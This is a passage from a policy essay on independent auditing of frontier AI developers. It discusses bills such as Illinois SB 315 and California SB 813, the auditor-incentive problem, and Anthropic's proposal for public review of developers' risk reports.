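Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports a much tougher test. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he compares advanced AI models to airplanes and argues that they should have to pass testing and auditing. Under his proposal, the government could block a release that didn't meet high safety standards. Two years earlier, Anthropic expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it wasn't yet obvious which standards AI systems should have to meet.

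That uncertainty is the best opposing argument. Ninia Linero of TechNet objected that Illinois was already asking private firms for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Her objection to SB 315 is somewhat exaggerated, because whether a test took place on time is a matter of fact. It would be a much better objection to an adequacy audit without criteria, where one auditor could reject a 1% yearly risk, another could accept it, and neither would be demonstrably wrong.

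The developer also pays the auditor. A lenient auditor can take a relaxed view on a question of judgement, but has to overlook evidence to give a good report on a factual question, which is risky if someone later investigates. Developers would have a reason to look for auditors who take relaxed views, and a favorable opinion on adequacy would be far more valuable to them than a finding that they had followed their own rules. The public would also be more likely to trust that opinion.

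An audit firm also has no special authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, a decision that affects everyone, including people who never use the model. Alaga and colleagues would ultimately leave that judgement to governments.

These objections are to auditors inventing the standard, and auditors could still apply one set by someone else. The July version of SB 813 separated these roles, and the Alliance for Secure AI supported it, arguing that a public commission should set and update the standards while independent auditors applied them. The SBTi and SBTi Services divide the work the same way. A government could begin with a few criteria that most experts accept, such as a maximum interval between tests or a required level of security for models above a certain capability, and leave the harder question of acceptable risk for later. These minimums might be too low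 at first, and developers could treat them as sufficient, but an auditor could at least fail a framework that didn't meet them.

Anthropic has proposed a smaller step that doesn't need an agreed standard. Under a regulatory framework it published with Amodei's essay, an independent evaluator would review a developer's risk report and state publicly whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. METR already does this for Anthropic, and a law could extend it to developers that haven't invited an outside review. The evaluator couldn't stop a release, but readers would learn if it considered the risk higher than the developer admitted. They might not learn this from the Illinois audit.
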